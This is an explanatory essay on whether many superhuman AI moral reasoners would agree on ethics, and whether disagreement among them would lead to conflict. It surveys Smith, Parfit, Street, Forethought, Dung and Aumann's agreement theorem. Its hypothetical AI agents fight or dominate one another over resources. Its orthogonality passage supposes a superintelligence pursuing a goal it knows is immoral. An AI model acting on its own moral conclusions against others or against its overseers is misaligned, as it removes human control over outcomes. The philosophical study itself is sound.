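# Moral Disagreement and Conflict among Many Superhuman Moral Reasoners

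## The question: many able moral reasoners who may not agree

Many AI systems could one day reason about ethics better than any human, come to different conclusions, and have enough power to act on them. Writers in moral philosophy and AI governance ask whether very good moral reasoning would lead such systems to agree, and whether they could live in peace if they disagreed.

Such a world could come about without anyone planning it. Several companies and states develop AI, each with its own training methods and rules for how a system should behave. Owners adapt the systems they acquire, and systems help to train their successors, so lineages develop their own habits of thought. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) also expects people to choose AI advisers with different training and personalities, and to run billions of private processes of reflection from different starting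 points. Nothing in these developments makes all the agents begin with the same moral views or revise them in the same way.

A *moral reasoner* is an agent that finds moral considerations, weighs them and applies them to cases. A *superhuman moral reasoner* does this better than the best humans. The term describes only skill at reasoning, so such an agent may still act badly. *Idealized moral reasoning* is moral reflection with full information, no errors of logic and unlimited time. No physical agent meets that standard, so a proof that idealized reasoners agree would not show that superhuman ones do.

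*Convergence* means that reasoners who start from different moral views end with the same one. They could all converge on a mistake. For this reason Forethought uses a more demanding test, "WAM-convergence", which requires convergence to be widespread, accurate and motivational. Where powerful agents do not converge, the result is *moral pluralism among agents*, a state of the world in which they hold different moral views. (Philosophers also use "pluralism" for the thesis that there are several basic values, which is a separate matter.)

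### Agents H and W

Suppose two agents, H and W, share a region with 100 units of resources. H wants the region filled with happy minds, while W wants its wild nature left untouched. H sees each unit left wild as a loss of good lives that could have been lived there, and W sees each unit filled with minds as nature destroyed. Both agents reason about ethics better than any human philosopher, each knows the other's arguments, and neither can identify a mistake in the other's reasoning.

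That last condition is weaker than it may look. In *Faultless disagreement*, Kolbel describes disputes in which neither thinker has made a mistake and neither would improve by giving up their belief. His examples mostly concern taste, though he lists moral value among the candidates. H and W may be in that position, or W may be wrong about the value of wilderness in a way that no available argument reveals. They could not tell which case they were in, and they would have the same trouble sharing the region in both.

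### Facts, values and motives

Many disputes that sound moral are about facts. In Forethought's example, two people may disagree over legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences for society. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, gives a simpler example in which Alice and Bob both want to go to the cinema, but she thinks it is open and he thinks it is closed. Evidence resolves such a dispute, and the disagreement is itself slight evidence. If an AI system had to decide for them and knew nothing else, it might assign a 50% chance that the cinema is open and tell them to check. H and W could also disagree about facts, if H believed that most animals in the region lead miserable lives and W did not. Superhuman reasoners should be good at resolving such differences and at correcting logical errors that a reasoner recognizes as soon as someone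 points them out.

*Fundamental moral disagreement* is disagreement that remains when the parties share all non-moral facts and make no errors of reasoning. *An Alternative to Relativism* defines a similar notion, *deep disagreement*, as disagreement that would persist even if the parties were fully informed and had no epistemic shortcomings. This condition is stricter if failing to recognize a moral reason counts as an epistemic shortcoming.

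Robinson's example of Emma and Fred shows how two people can differ in their moral beliefs but share the same desires. Emma thinks they should both give up their vacations and donate the money, because people with means have a strong obligation to help those in need. Fred denies that there is such an obligation. They have an equally strong desire to keep going on vacation, and both want to do so only if it is morally permissible.

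Robinson assumes that there is a fact about who is right, which some philosophers deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* explains that if moral convictions are desires, a moral disagreement can consist of desires that cannot be satisfied together and that motivate different actions. Which account is correct affects whether H should treat W's view as evidence about what is right or as a rival desire to bargain with, but the region has only 100 units either way.

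Finally, reasoners can share a moral belief without sharing the motivation to act on it. W might accept H's arguments that happy minds matter more than wild nature, but might still not help to fill the region. *Internalists* about moral judgment hold that believing an act is wrong makes a person at least somewhat averse to it, while *externalists* think a person could sincerely believe that stealing is wrong and be no less willing to steal. Forethought finds an obstacle on either view. If externalists are right, a society could converge on the correct morality and not act on it. If internalists are right, people may prefer not to learn moral truths that would move them to act against their own interests.

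Whether an agent acts on a moral conclusion depends largely on what it cared about to begin with. Philosophers distinguish wanting to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be (the good *de dicto*), from wanting some particular thing that one happens to believe is best (the good *de re*). If W's designers gave it a *de re* concern for wilderness, W could become convinced that guarding the wilderness is not best and still go on doing it. Peace therefore depends most directly on *motivational convergence*, in which agents converge in what they are moved to do as well as in what they believe. Even a shared morality that moves everyone may not be enough. Two agents might both accept that every agent ought to put its own owner first, and they would work against each other because they both acted on that view.

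### From disagreement to conflict

A moral disagreement ends in conflict only if four conditions all hold. The agents must reach different conclusions, and those conclusions must give them aims that they cannot all achieve. They must also have the power to pursue those aims against each other, and they must fail to reach a settlement.

Able moral reasoners may have no moral disagreement to fight over if they converge, which philosophers dispute, or if their differences turn out to be factual. Even those who reach different moral conclusions may still favor the same things. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasant experience is good for a person, and someone who thinks that only the satisfaction of preferences is, will normally both favor good health, though neither values it for its own sake. Forethought warns that such agreement may not last. Once the easy improvements that everybody wants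 are complete, and technology lets agents produce exactly what each person values, the two ideals diverge. The hedonist's best life might resemble undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left in it. If that is right, agents with great power could clash over moral differences that humans today can ignore.

Some aims are compatible. Two moral views are *resource-compatible* if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. H's and W's views would be resource-compatible if happy minds could live in the region without disturbing it, but they are not, because W wants the region untouched.

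Whether moral disagreement leads to conflict also depends on power. An agent with an unusual moral view may control nothing, or its operators may prevent it from acting on its conclusions. In either case, others face a critic rather than an enemy. Overwhelming power can also prevent a fight. If H is so strong that W does not resist, H fills all 100 units and the region is at peace. This outcome is a catastrophe by W's moral view, so the absence of fighting is a poor measure of how well things have gone.

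Agents with incompatible aims and real power may still settle. H and W could take 50 units each. A fight would use up resources both want, and it might kill the minds H cares about and burn the forests W cares about, so both have moral and practical reasons to avoid it. Game theorists call the set of settlements that every party prefers to fighting the *bargaining range*. If the range is not empty and the parties still fight, they could not find such a settlement or could not trust each other to keep it.

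### Moralized conflict and conflicts of interest

*Moralized conflict* is costly conflict in which at least one side fights for what it believes is right. In a pure conflict of interest, by contrast, each side wants something for itself and doesn't object to the other wanting something else. In Robinson's example, Carla and Dan want to take a trip together, but she wants to ski cross-country and he wants to snorkel. There is no truth about which holiday is better, so the natural answer is a compromise such as taking turns, and neither of them does wrong by accepting it.

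For W, accepting half the region is a different sort of bargain, because it means consenting to the destruction of the other half. W is also harder to compensate. Carla could make it up to Dan with a better hotel, but W has no use for a gift unless it protects nature somewhere. W also cares about nature outside the region, which someone interested only in their own territory might not.

Growing wealth may also ease conflicts of self-interest more than moral conflicts. Forethought notes that self-interested wants typically become less urgent as a person gets richer, while altruistic wants fade more slowly and may not fade at all, in which case twice the resources are always worth twice as much. This is only a tendency, since a selfish agent could want an unlimited number of galaxies as collector's items, and many moral aims require only modest resources.

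Moral conviction brings further difficulties among humans. Lyreskog, Wilkinson and Atuire (2025), in *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement*, identified seven characteristics that distinguish radical moral disagreements from ordinary ones. They include intransigence even under ideal conditions for resolution, emotional intensity that precludes compromise, progressive polarization, and censure that limits public discourse. How many of these would appear among AI agents is unclear. Anger may be peculiar to creatures like us, but an agent can be intransigent without it if it places no value on anything the other side has to offer.

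### Origins of the question

Philosophers first turned to idealized reasoners to say what makes a moral judgment correct. In the eighteenth century, Adam Smith appealed to the reactions of an impartial and well-informed spectator. Firth (1951), in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, gave the idea its best-known modern form. He held that to apply an ethical term to something is to claim that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Such an observer knows all the non-ethical facts, and Firth allowed that a plausible account of it would be "a partial description of God". His definition assumes that all ideal observers would react the same way, but they might not. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, cites Thomas Carson's 1984 suggestion that ideal observers might agree on only some moral issues, which would support a position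 between extreme objectivism and extreme relativism. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), described *reflective equilibrium*, the state in which a person has adjusted general principles and particular judgments until they fit each other. Since each person starts from their own judgments, two people could reach equilibrium in different places. Philosophers worried about what that possibility meant for the standing of morality. The notice for a lecture on Canal-U, *The Persistence of Moral Disagreement*, says that on some ideal observer theories, disagreement that survived ideal conditions would entail relativism or skepticism.

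In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) used idealization to propose that a superintelligent system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up farther together. He did not assume that these extrapolated wishes would agree. The system would act where many people's wishes cohered and no strong opposition countered them, and it would need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to steer humanity toward a specific one. Where wishes failed to converge, it would leave options open, and if humanity's volition proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt must "fail visibly and safely". Yudkowsky also imagined rival AI projects with opposed moralities, each worried about its own errors and anxious not to give anyone a motive to fight over the system's starting point. He did not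 know whether they would have anything left to fight over, but guessed that projects in the same doubt could agree not to care.

His proposal still relied on a single system to combine everyone's wishes. Forethought considers a future in which many parties hold power and each has superintelligent advice. It thinks widespread, accurate and motivational convergence is unlikely, and places more hope in partial convergence combined with trade between people who hold different moral views.

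### Kinds of evidence

Superhuman moral reasoners do not yet exist, so all the evidence about how they would disagree is indirect. Philosophers argue about what idealized reasoners would conclude, but they rely on premises about the nature of morality that other philosophers reject. Mathematicians and economists have proved theorems about when rational agents must agree, but these apply only to agents that meet the theorems' assumptions. Game theorists and modelers of whole societies work out what follows from aims and powers that they choose themselves. Psychologists and political scientists observe real moral disagreement and bargaining, but among humans, who have little time and partial information and who lose their tempers. Researchers can also have existing AI systems debate and bargain with one another. These are the closest systems to H and W now available, but many of them have learned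 from much the same text, and experiments rarely give them control of anything comparable to 100 units of land.

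## Philosophical arguments on whether ideal moral reasoners would agree

Two well-known claims support the idea that ideal moral reasoners would agree. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational agents would want the same things. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that people in ideal conditions for moral thinking would have similar moral beliefs. Smith's claim would give more reason to expect peace, because it is about what agents want, but it is also harder to defend.

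### Would fully rational agents want the same things?

Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, summarizes the puzzle that Smith set out to solve. People believe that moral statements are objective. They also believe that accepting a moral statement gives a person some motivation to act on it. Yet on a theory that goes back to David Hume, motivation comes from desires, and desires differ from person to person. It is hard to see how a judgment could be true for everybody and also be sure to move everybody. Smith's solution went roughly as follows:

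1. An agent has a reason to do something in given circumstances if a fully rational version of that agent would want it to.
2. Reasons hold for everyone alike, so there can be reasons only if all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires about what to do in those circumstances.
3. Fully rational agents would converge in this way.
4. Reasons therefore exist, and the moral ones apply to every agent, whatever it happens to want now.

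Whether fully rational agents would agree depends largely on what "fully rational" means. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, lists Smith's conditions. A fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes imagining its options properly and making no mistakes about means and ends. Smith took these conditions from Bernard Williams and added that the agent must not be depressed or apathetic and must care whether its desires are coherent and justified. None of these conditions specifies a particular aim. If they did, the claim that fully rational agents would agree would be empty, since anyone can guarantee agreement by declaring that only agents who reach the approved conclusions have deliberated properly.

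The claim also covers every possible agent. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) imagines a world where everyone wants only that there be as much pleasure as possible. They all agree, but only by accident. Everyone in another possible world might want something else, and morality would then depend on what people in each world happened to want. To rule this out, Smith needed convergence among all possible beings that could reason well, however they came to exist.

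Smith defended step 3 by claiming that when people argue carefully about ethics, their beliefs about what is desirable change, and coherence requires their desires to follow. As evidence, he said that moral argument tends to bring people into agreement, which he explained as convergence on truths that reflection alone can reveal. He added that critics overlook how much people already agree on, that argument has helped to end disputes that once seemed as hard to resolve as today's, and that some current disputes clearly result from poor reasoning.

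One objection is that well-informed people still like different flavors of ice cream. Smith answered that a taste is part of an agent's circumstances. Someone who prefers beer can agree that a bar with good wine would be worth visiting if they preferred wine. Rational agents could therefore differ in their tastes and still agree about what to do given each set of tastes.

Moral views don't fit this treatment. Sobel borrows an example from Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it in any situation where he likes it. Gibbard is also against cruelty, but he wants not to be cruel even in a situation where he would want to be. He calls attitudes of the second kind ideals. H's concern for happy minds is an ideal. If H learned that an upgrade would make it indifferent to them, it would not conclude that the upgraded H may as well ignore them. Full convergence therefore requires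 all rational agents to agree about which of their preferences are mere tastes and to hold the same ideals. This includes personal ideals, such as wanting to dress fashionably however one comes to feel about fashion, which people hold without thinking it irrational to lack them.

Sobel also rejects step 2. If reasons require universal convergence, then discovering that rational agents diverge would mean that nobody has a reason to avoid pain, which he finds hard to take seriously. Liking chocolate seems enough to give a person a reason to choose it. If Sobel is right, H and W could learn that they will never converge and still have good reason to keep pursuing their separate aims.

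Sobel thinks the history of moral agreement shows little about what good reasoning can do. Many of the arguments that produced consensus contained factual and logical mistakes, or were aimed at people in no position to object. Others succeeded because the speaker was persuasive for reasons unrelated to the argument. Most of these arguments took place among people who shared a moral education and vocabulary and already agreed about a great deal. Religious authority also produced much of the agreement, although Smith endorsed Parfit's remark that ethics without religion is too young for anyone to predict whether it will reach agreement as mathematics has. Sobel asks for cases in which radically different cultures converged because of facts and logic. Separately developed AI systems might provide such a case, but systems that learned from the same human texts would resemble members of a single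 culture.

Agents who converge in Smith's sense could also still come into conflict. He counts agents as having the same desire when they would express it in the same first-person words, so a population of agents who each wanted only their own pleasure would have converged. Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View*, points out that two runners who both want to win want incompatible things. He also imagines two parents, each with a drowning child, and only one life preserver. Both parents could be ideal reasoners who accept the same principles about parents and children, and each would still try to get the life preserver for their own child.

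### Who counts as an ideal reasoner?

Smith now considers his original argument for convergence a failure. He explains why by imagining two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each studies the other's premises, finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them, and brings their own beliefs and desires into harmony. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible. Shcanlon ends up a contractualist, who looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To show that ideal reasoners converge, Smith must say which of the two started from bad premises. He can't define bad premises as those that lead away from the moral truth, because his theory defines the moral truth as whatever ideal reasoners would converge on. In 1994 he tried to disqualify reasoners guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he couldn't say what either was without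 presupposing which conclusions were correct.

Parfit avoided this circle because he believed that there are moral truths whether or not anyone converges on them. His Convergence Claim is about normative beliefs, which are beliefs about what is good or right or what people have reason to do. He predicted that people would have similar normative beliefs if they all knew the relevant non-normative facts, used the same normative concepts, understood and carefully reflected on the relevant arguments, and were free of any distorting influence. He wrote that if deep conflicts would remain even in these conditions, it would be hard to defend the view that people can recognize moral truths by intuition.

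The last condition has attracted the most suspicion, because "distorting influence" can be interpreted very broadly. If Shinger and Shcanlon still disagree after a thousand years, a defender of the claim can say that upbringing, temperament or some hidden bias must be distorting the judgment of one of them. A defender could also interpret the requirement of shared concepts broadly, by saying that anyone who ranks wilderness above happy minds must mean something different by "good". If every dissenter turns out to fail some condition, no disagreement counts against the claim, and it gives no basis for predicting how real agents will behave.

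The condition is useful when someone can identify a distortion without first settling the moral question. A slaveholder's income is a reason to distrust his defense of slavery, since money biases people's judgment about many other subjects. There is no similar independent reason to distrust H or W, since neither profits personally from its view. W's designers may have trained it to care about wilderness, but H's designers trained H to care about happy minds, and calling only one of these training processes a distortion means taking a side in the moral dispute. Superhuman reasoners might trace the causes of their beliefs far better than people can, but they would still have to decide which causes were good ones.

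Parfit also argued that the best versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism and rule consequentialism condemn the same acts. If he was right, three large groups of moral philosophers disagree less than they think. But his argument concerns theories that humans already hold, and it doesn't show that a reasoner who starts with none of the three would come to agree with them.

### Coherent agents with strange values

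The opposing case often starts from one of Parfit's own examples, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would.

Parfit thought this man irrational. Sharon Street defended him in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) as one of what she called ideally coherent eccentrics. Another is a Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer, and whose beliefs and desires are fully coherent. Street thinks that what an agent has reason to do depends on what follows from its own values. Her critics reply that Caligula is obviously making a mistake even if his values are coherent. Street thinks they are picturing a confused human being. In her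 view, a coherent eccentric's entire psychology would have to support the odd value, and such a creature would seem more like an alien than like a person who has made a mistake.

It takes some work to make the Tuesday man coherent. As *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) recounts, Street saw that if his preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict. He would schedule an agonizing operation for Tuesday and regret it as soon as the day began. The eccentrics who matter most for convergence are those without this conflict, and W looks like one of them. It values wild nature today, expects to value it tomorrow, and makes all its plans accordingly.

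Parfit answered that reasons come from the things we care about, not from the fact that we care about them. He thought the way agony feels gives everyone a reason to want to avoid it, whichever day it falls on, and that anyone who doesn't respond to that reason is making a mistake, however coherent their desires are. He could add that the Convergence Claim is about actual people, and hardly any of them are indifferent to their own future agony. This second reply is much weaker for artificial agents, because training could produce minds that evolution never would.

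Even if the first reply is correct, it doesn't show that ideal reasoners would agree. An eccentric who fails to see a reason may have no contradiction in his views that would lead him to it, and more intelligence would not obviously help. Parfit could say that an ideal reasoner sees all the reasons. Ideal reasoners would then agree by definition, but nobody could tell from an agent's skill at argument whether it is one of them.

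### A smaller convergence

Smith has since looked for an argument for convergence that doesn't rest on moral premises. He starts from the idea that some kinds of things come with a standard for judging their members. A good parasite, for instance, is one that succeeds in living off its host. Agents form beliefs about means and act to satisfy their desires, so he takes the best agents to be those that reliably do what they have most reason to do, both in their actual situation and in others they could easily have faced.

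Suppose that an agent's reasons depend only on its own coherent desires, as followers of Hume believe. Its earlier self may spoil what its later self wants, as the Tuesday man's does. Other agents may also get in its way, unless they happen to have compatible desires, are too weak to resist, or live out of reach. An agent is more secure if everyone wants all agents to have the abilities and knowledge they need to pursue their aims, and wants not to interfere with that pursuit. Smith concludes that both desires are part of what makes an agent ideal, so all ideal agents have them.

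On this account, ideal agents want to help and not to interfere, and otherwise do whatever they like. Smith accepts that their remaining aims are arbitrary, a view he rejected in 1994. He also grants that the argument leaves the weights of the two shared desires very vague, and expects people to need social rules to make them precise.

The argument seems weakest where power is very unequal. An agent strong enough to dominate every rival it is likely to meet can already rely on doing what it wants, and a desire not to interfere would make it little safer. Smith would reply that the agent is weaker in some nearby possible situation. It is unclear how much this should matter to an agent with good evidence of its own strength. Smith also defers the argument that his account beats all its competitors.

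### Choosing how to idealize

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts the assumption made so far that there is a single process of ideal reflection every agent could go through. He considers the view that something is valuable for an agent if the agent would value it after some process of idealization, but there are many such processes. An agent could imagine itself thinking alone for a million years, arguing with copies of itself, or living through a thousand different kinds of life. Each of the resulting selves would know far more than the present one, but they might not value the same things.

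The agent has to decide which of these selves to trust. It can consult its present values, but these may not settle the question, since few agents have firm views about how much they should let a million years of solitude change them. It can ask an idealized version of itself to choose, but then it needs a procedure for producing that adviser. Carlsmith concludes that nobody can defer to an idealized self forever, and that at some point people have to decide who to be, often without waiting for ideal conditions.

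Forethought gives a more detailed list of choices that any agent must make when it reflects. The agent has to decide whether consistency matters to it and how to resolve conflicts among its preferences. It has to weigh its initial intuitions against a theory's simplicity and explanatory power. It also has to decide which arguments should persuade it and how far from its starting point it is willing to go. Two copies of the same agent that made these choices differently could end up as H and W.

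None of this proves that idealized values diverge. If nearly every reasonable procedure led an agent to the same values, the choice of procedure would hardly matter. Whether they do depends partly on the particular agent, and nobody has been able to run the procedures and compare the results.

### How far present agreement can be trusted

Surveys confirm that people already agree about a good deal. *Convergence and Compromise*, written by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for Forethought, gives several reasons not to infer from this that more reflection would produce more agreement. One is that people with different ideals often agree because they want the same means, such as good health.

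Pressure to conform can also produce moral agreement. People with unusual moral views face disapproval and find it harder to trade and cooperate, and public conformity tends to change private belief eventually. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the Church's president announced a divine revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons today disapprove of it. Many countries abolished slavery because Britain pressed them to, and Germany and Japan embraced democratic values after losing World War II. Such agreement depends on who has power over whom, and it could fade among agents strong enough to ignore each other's disapproval.

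Moral progress over the last few centuries is no better a guide. Forethought suggests that liberal values may have spread through historical luck, because they suited industrial economies, or because trading partners had an incentive to think alike. None of these causes would keep working if human labor lost its economic value. Much past progress also happened because mistreated groups protested, but neither W's wilderness nor the 200 million chickens that people slaughter every day can protest.

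Finally, people have done very little moral reflection so far, so any similarity in their current views is weak evidence that they would agree after much more reflection. Two people who set out from the same spot must still be close together after walking ten metres, even if they are heading in different directions. If their headings differ by one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. With advanced technology, people could also change their own natures as they reflect.

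Forethought pictures reflection as an at least partly random walk through a space of moral views. How far apart two such reasoners end up depends on whether anything pulls them toward the same view. If they start together and each takes steps of equal length in random directions, their typical distance apart after *n* steps is √(2*n*) step lengths, or about 4.5 after ten steps and about 1,400 after a million. If each reasoner also moves 1% of the way toward the same fixed view at every step, their typical distance apart levels off at about ten step lengths, however long they continue.

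Long reflection therefore drives reasoners apart only if nothing leads them to the same view. Forethought says they might converge because the arguments for the correct moral view are much stronger than those for its rivals, or because good experiences incline whoever has them to believe those experiences are good. It doesn't think shared human nature would be enough, so it doubts the popular view that humans would converge with one another while AI systems and aliens would not. It thinks it more likely that either almost nobody would converge or a good share of humans, AI systems and aliens would. If so, H and W are not much more likely to agree because both are AI systems.

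### Two utilitarians

Forethought's main argument is a dilemma. If moral anti-realism is true, there are no moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, and nothing leads different reasoners to exactly the same view. If moral realism is true, there are such facts, and reasoners are more likely to agree about what is right, but they may not be motivated to do it.

Whether anti-realists should expect ideal moral reasoners to agree depends on their version of anti-realism. On the simplest version, an outcome is morally better for a person just if that person prefers it. People's preferences already conflict, not least because each person cares especially about avoiding their own starvation, and nobody should expect everyone else to come to share their preferences. A more sophisticated version defines what is morally better for each person by what an idealized version of that person would prefer.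 This allows for agreement, but only if idealizing each person leads to the same preferences. Anti-realists who are suspicious of claims of objective moral correctness have no obvious reason to believe that one way of idealizing is objectively correct.

The reasoners would also have to agree on many details, which Forethought calls free parameters. These include which goods matter besides wellbeing, how to trade one good against another, and the exact rate at which more of a good adds less value. Two reasoners who converge on classical utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome contains the most happiness, would still need to agree about what happiness is, which experiences have the most of it, and which physical structures produce those experiences most efficiently. They could share a theory of which physical systems have minds and still differ about what is worth experiencing.

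In an example with invented numbers, two such utilitarians, A and B, both think only happiness matters. A thinks happiness depends on how intense the pleasant feeling is at each moment, while B thinks an experience contains happiness only if it belongs to a varied life that someone can remember. They can spend a unit of resources on any of three things.

| Use of one unit | Value according to A | Value according to B |
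|---|---|---|
| An ordinary happy human life | 1 | 1 |
| Tiny minds that repeat one moment of bliss | 100 | 0 |
| Large minds with long, varied and joyful lives | 10 | 100 |

As long as only ordinary lives are possible, A and B want the same thing and may never discover that they disagree. Once all three are possible, A wants to spend all 100 units on repeated bliss, which is worth 10,000 to A and nothing to B. B's favorite plan is worth 10,000 to B but only 1,000 to A, so under that plan A would lose 90% of the value it could have had. The same disagreement now affects what they want because they can choose between exactly those experiences on which their definitions differ. Each looks for the highest value per unit, so each puts everything into an option that the other values much less.

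Forethought adds that shared human preferences are far too imprecise to settle such questions. It compares hoping that they would to hoping that two people will pick the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack. The comparison is stronger the more strongly the agents optimize. A and B could live together comfortably if each accepted a good outcome instead of insisting on the best one.

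### Knowing what is right and wanting something else

If moral realism is true, there are moral facts that reasoners could converge on. But Forethought expects the gap between morality and motivation to be wider in that case, because facts that don't depend on anyone's preferences could turn out to be strange and unwelcome.

Many people do not treat their moral views as guesses about an unknown truth. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, but seldom ask whether it is mistaken. Someone with superintelligent advisers could likewise allow only reflection that takes environmentalism or a religion for granted. Forethought also imagines a person buying a birthday present for their partner. They might suspect that after countless years of reflection they could no longer justify giving their partner's interests special weight. Most people would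 buy the present anyway. Hearing the arguments might not help, since a case that convinces a mind after millions of years of thought could be as hard to explain to them as the importance of online privacy would be to a Sumerian priest.

Artificial agents could be more willing to change. Their designers might give them a *de dicto* desire to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, and an agent with that desire would welcome a strange moral truth. But designers would have to choose to instill this desire and succeed. Dung (2024) argues in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that intelligence alone would not produce it.

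Some historical evidence supports the view that Dung opposes. Few great scientists supported Nazi Germany, although Werner Heisenberg is a striking exception, and most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler. Their intelligence seems to have helped them see what was wrong with Nazism. If so, a superintelligent system should see that killing all humans is wrong. Even ordinary people can ask whether their goals are reasonable and change them, so such a system should be able to as well.

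Dung can accept nearly all of this. He defends the *orthogonality thesis* of Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, which states that an agent's intelligence and its final goals (the things it wants for their own sake) are independent. He thinks the thesis is compatible with a superintelligent system that knows which goals are moral and can revise its own. But the system usually has no reason to revise them. If its only final goal is G, which has nothing to do with morality, it judges every action by how well the action serves G, and giving up G would normally serve G badly. Similarly, a football player whose only goal is for the team to win has no reason to take a pill that would make them support the opposing team.

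This argument assumes that agents revise their final goals only to serve the goals they already have. Smith's account of how reasoners converge contradicts that assumption. He thinks it is incoherent to believe that something is desirable without desiring it, and that reasoners who notice this incoherence will change their desires. Internalists would also object. Dung considers and rejects an objection that combines internalism with moral realism. He also gives what he calls tentative reasons to expect the orthogonality thesis to hold for systems built with something like today's machine learning, especially reinforcement learning.

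How an agent responds to incoherence of this kind may depend on how it came to be. Humans often feel uncomfortable when they act against their own moral beliefs, and some change their behavior as a result. A system without that discomfort could argue very well that G is wrong and still pursue it. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) holds that a system has an ethics of its own only if it can derive moral principles, intend to act on them, and critically revise them. Dung's agent has the first capacity but not the second, so Lu would not credit it with an ethics of its own, though it could still be a superhuman moral reasoner.

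### What each view predicts for H and W

If realism is true, there is a correct answer to how H and W should use their 100 units, and whenever they disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong. Robert Aumann's theorem on disagreement between rational agents might then apply to them, if they meet its conditions. Suppose the answer favors H and W comes to believe it. If internalism is true, W will feel some pull toward helping H, though not necessarily enough to outweigh its other desires. If externalism is true, W may feel none, in which case H would have no moral argument left to offer and would need to bargain.

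On the simplest form of anti-realism, H and W have preferences but no moral facts to discover. Once they have corrected their factual errors, further moral debate can resolve their disagreement only if it happens to change what one of them wants. The same is true if moral convictions are a kind of desire.

The more sophisticated version allows that reflection might bring H and W closer. H might come to see some value in wilderness and W some value in happy minds, until they disagreed only about how much one is worth relative to the other. Suppose that H values a unit filled with minds at 1 and a wild unit at 0.99, while W values them at 1 and 1.01. H would still want all 100 units filled, and W would still want all 100 left wild. But H would lose only 1% of what it wanted if W had its way, and W would lose about as little if H did, so they would have almost nothing to gain from a fight. A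 and B also agreed about nearly everything, but either of them could lose most or all of what it valued. The number of moral questions on which two agents agree is therefore a poor guide to whether they can live together, which depends on how much each would lose, by its own moral view, under the other's preferred plan.

On Smith's recent view, ideal agents want every agent to have the means to pursue its aims, but a forest isn't an agent, and neither is a happy mind that nobody has created yet. The aims that divide H and W would therefore be among the arbitrary ones that agents may pursue as they like, and neither could demand that the other give up its aim on the grounds that it is irrational. Each would want not to interfere with the other, but anything H does with a unit of land interferes with W, so they would need a rule for dividing the region.

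Lu warns that philosophers developed these theories with humans in mind and may have to revise them substantially before applying them to AI systems that have their own ethics. For example, much of internalism's appeal comes from the observation that a person who sincerely calls stealing wrong is usually somewhat reluctant to steal, and nobody yet knows whether that would be true of W.

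## Theorems on when rational agents must agree

Under certain conditions, rational agents who talk to each other must end up with the same beliefs. Aumann (1976) proved the central theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree*. Later authors showed how agents could reach agreement through conversation and how long this would take. Whether these results apply to moral reasoners depends on what a moral disagreement is about and where the reasoners' starting beliefs come from.

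### Aumann's theorem

The theorem concerns Bayesian agents. Each starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible state of the world, and updates it by the rules of probability as it learns more. The result is its *posterior*. Something is *common knowledge* between two agents if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

If two agents have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. This holds even if the agents have quite different evidence and never show it to each other.

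To state this exactly, let *p* be the common prior over a set of states. Each agent's information divides the states into cells that do not overlap. The agent learns which cell contains the true state but cannot tell apart the states inside it. If agent *i* is in cell *Pᵢ*, its posterior for an event *A* is

*qᵢ* = *p*(*A* ∩ *Pᵢ*) / *p*(*Pᵢ*).

The argument uses the finest division of the states that doesn't split any cell of either agent. An event is common knowledge if it includes all of *P*, the cell of this coarser division that contains the true state.

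To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that the agents' posteriors are *q₁* and *q₂*. Agent 1 then has posterior *q₁* in each of its cells inside *P*, so *A* accounts for a fraction *q₁* of the probability of each cell, and therefore of *P* as a whole. By the same reasoning with agent 2's cells, *A* accounts for a fraction *q₂* of the probability of *P*, so *q₁* = *q₂*.

### A conversation that ends in agreement

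Two agents can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Aumann showed this with a small example, which can represent a factual question on which H and W differ, such as whether most animals in their region lead miserable lives. There are four equally likely states, and the answer is yes in states 1 and 4. H can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and W only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. The true state is 1.

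H's posterior for the event {1, 4} is 1/2, and W's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's posterior, yet the two posteriors differ. W thinks the state might be 3, and in state 3 H could not rule out state 4, where W's posterior would be 1. So W is unsure whether H knows W's posterior, and the posteriors are not common knowledge.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that two agents with a common prior and finitely many cells will reach the same posterior if they keep announcing their current posteriors. If H speaks first, the conversation goes as follows.

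| Speaker | Announcement | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| H | 1/2 | Nothing, since H would announce 1/2 in any state |
| W | 1/3 | The state is not 4, where W would have announced 1 |
| H | 1/2 | The state is not 3, where H would now have announced 0 |
| W | 1/2 | Nothing new, and the two now agree |

H's second announcement is the same as its first but gives W new information. If H had seen {3, 4}, it would have known that the state was 3 once W had ruled out state 4. H still announces 1/2, so W can rule out state 3 and is left with {1, 2}.

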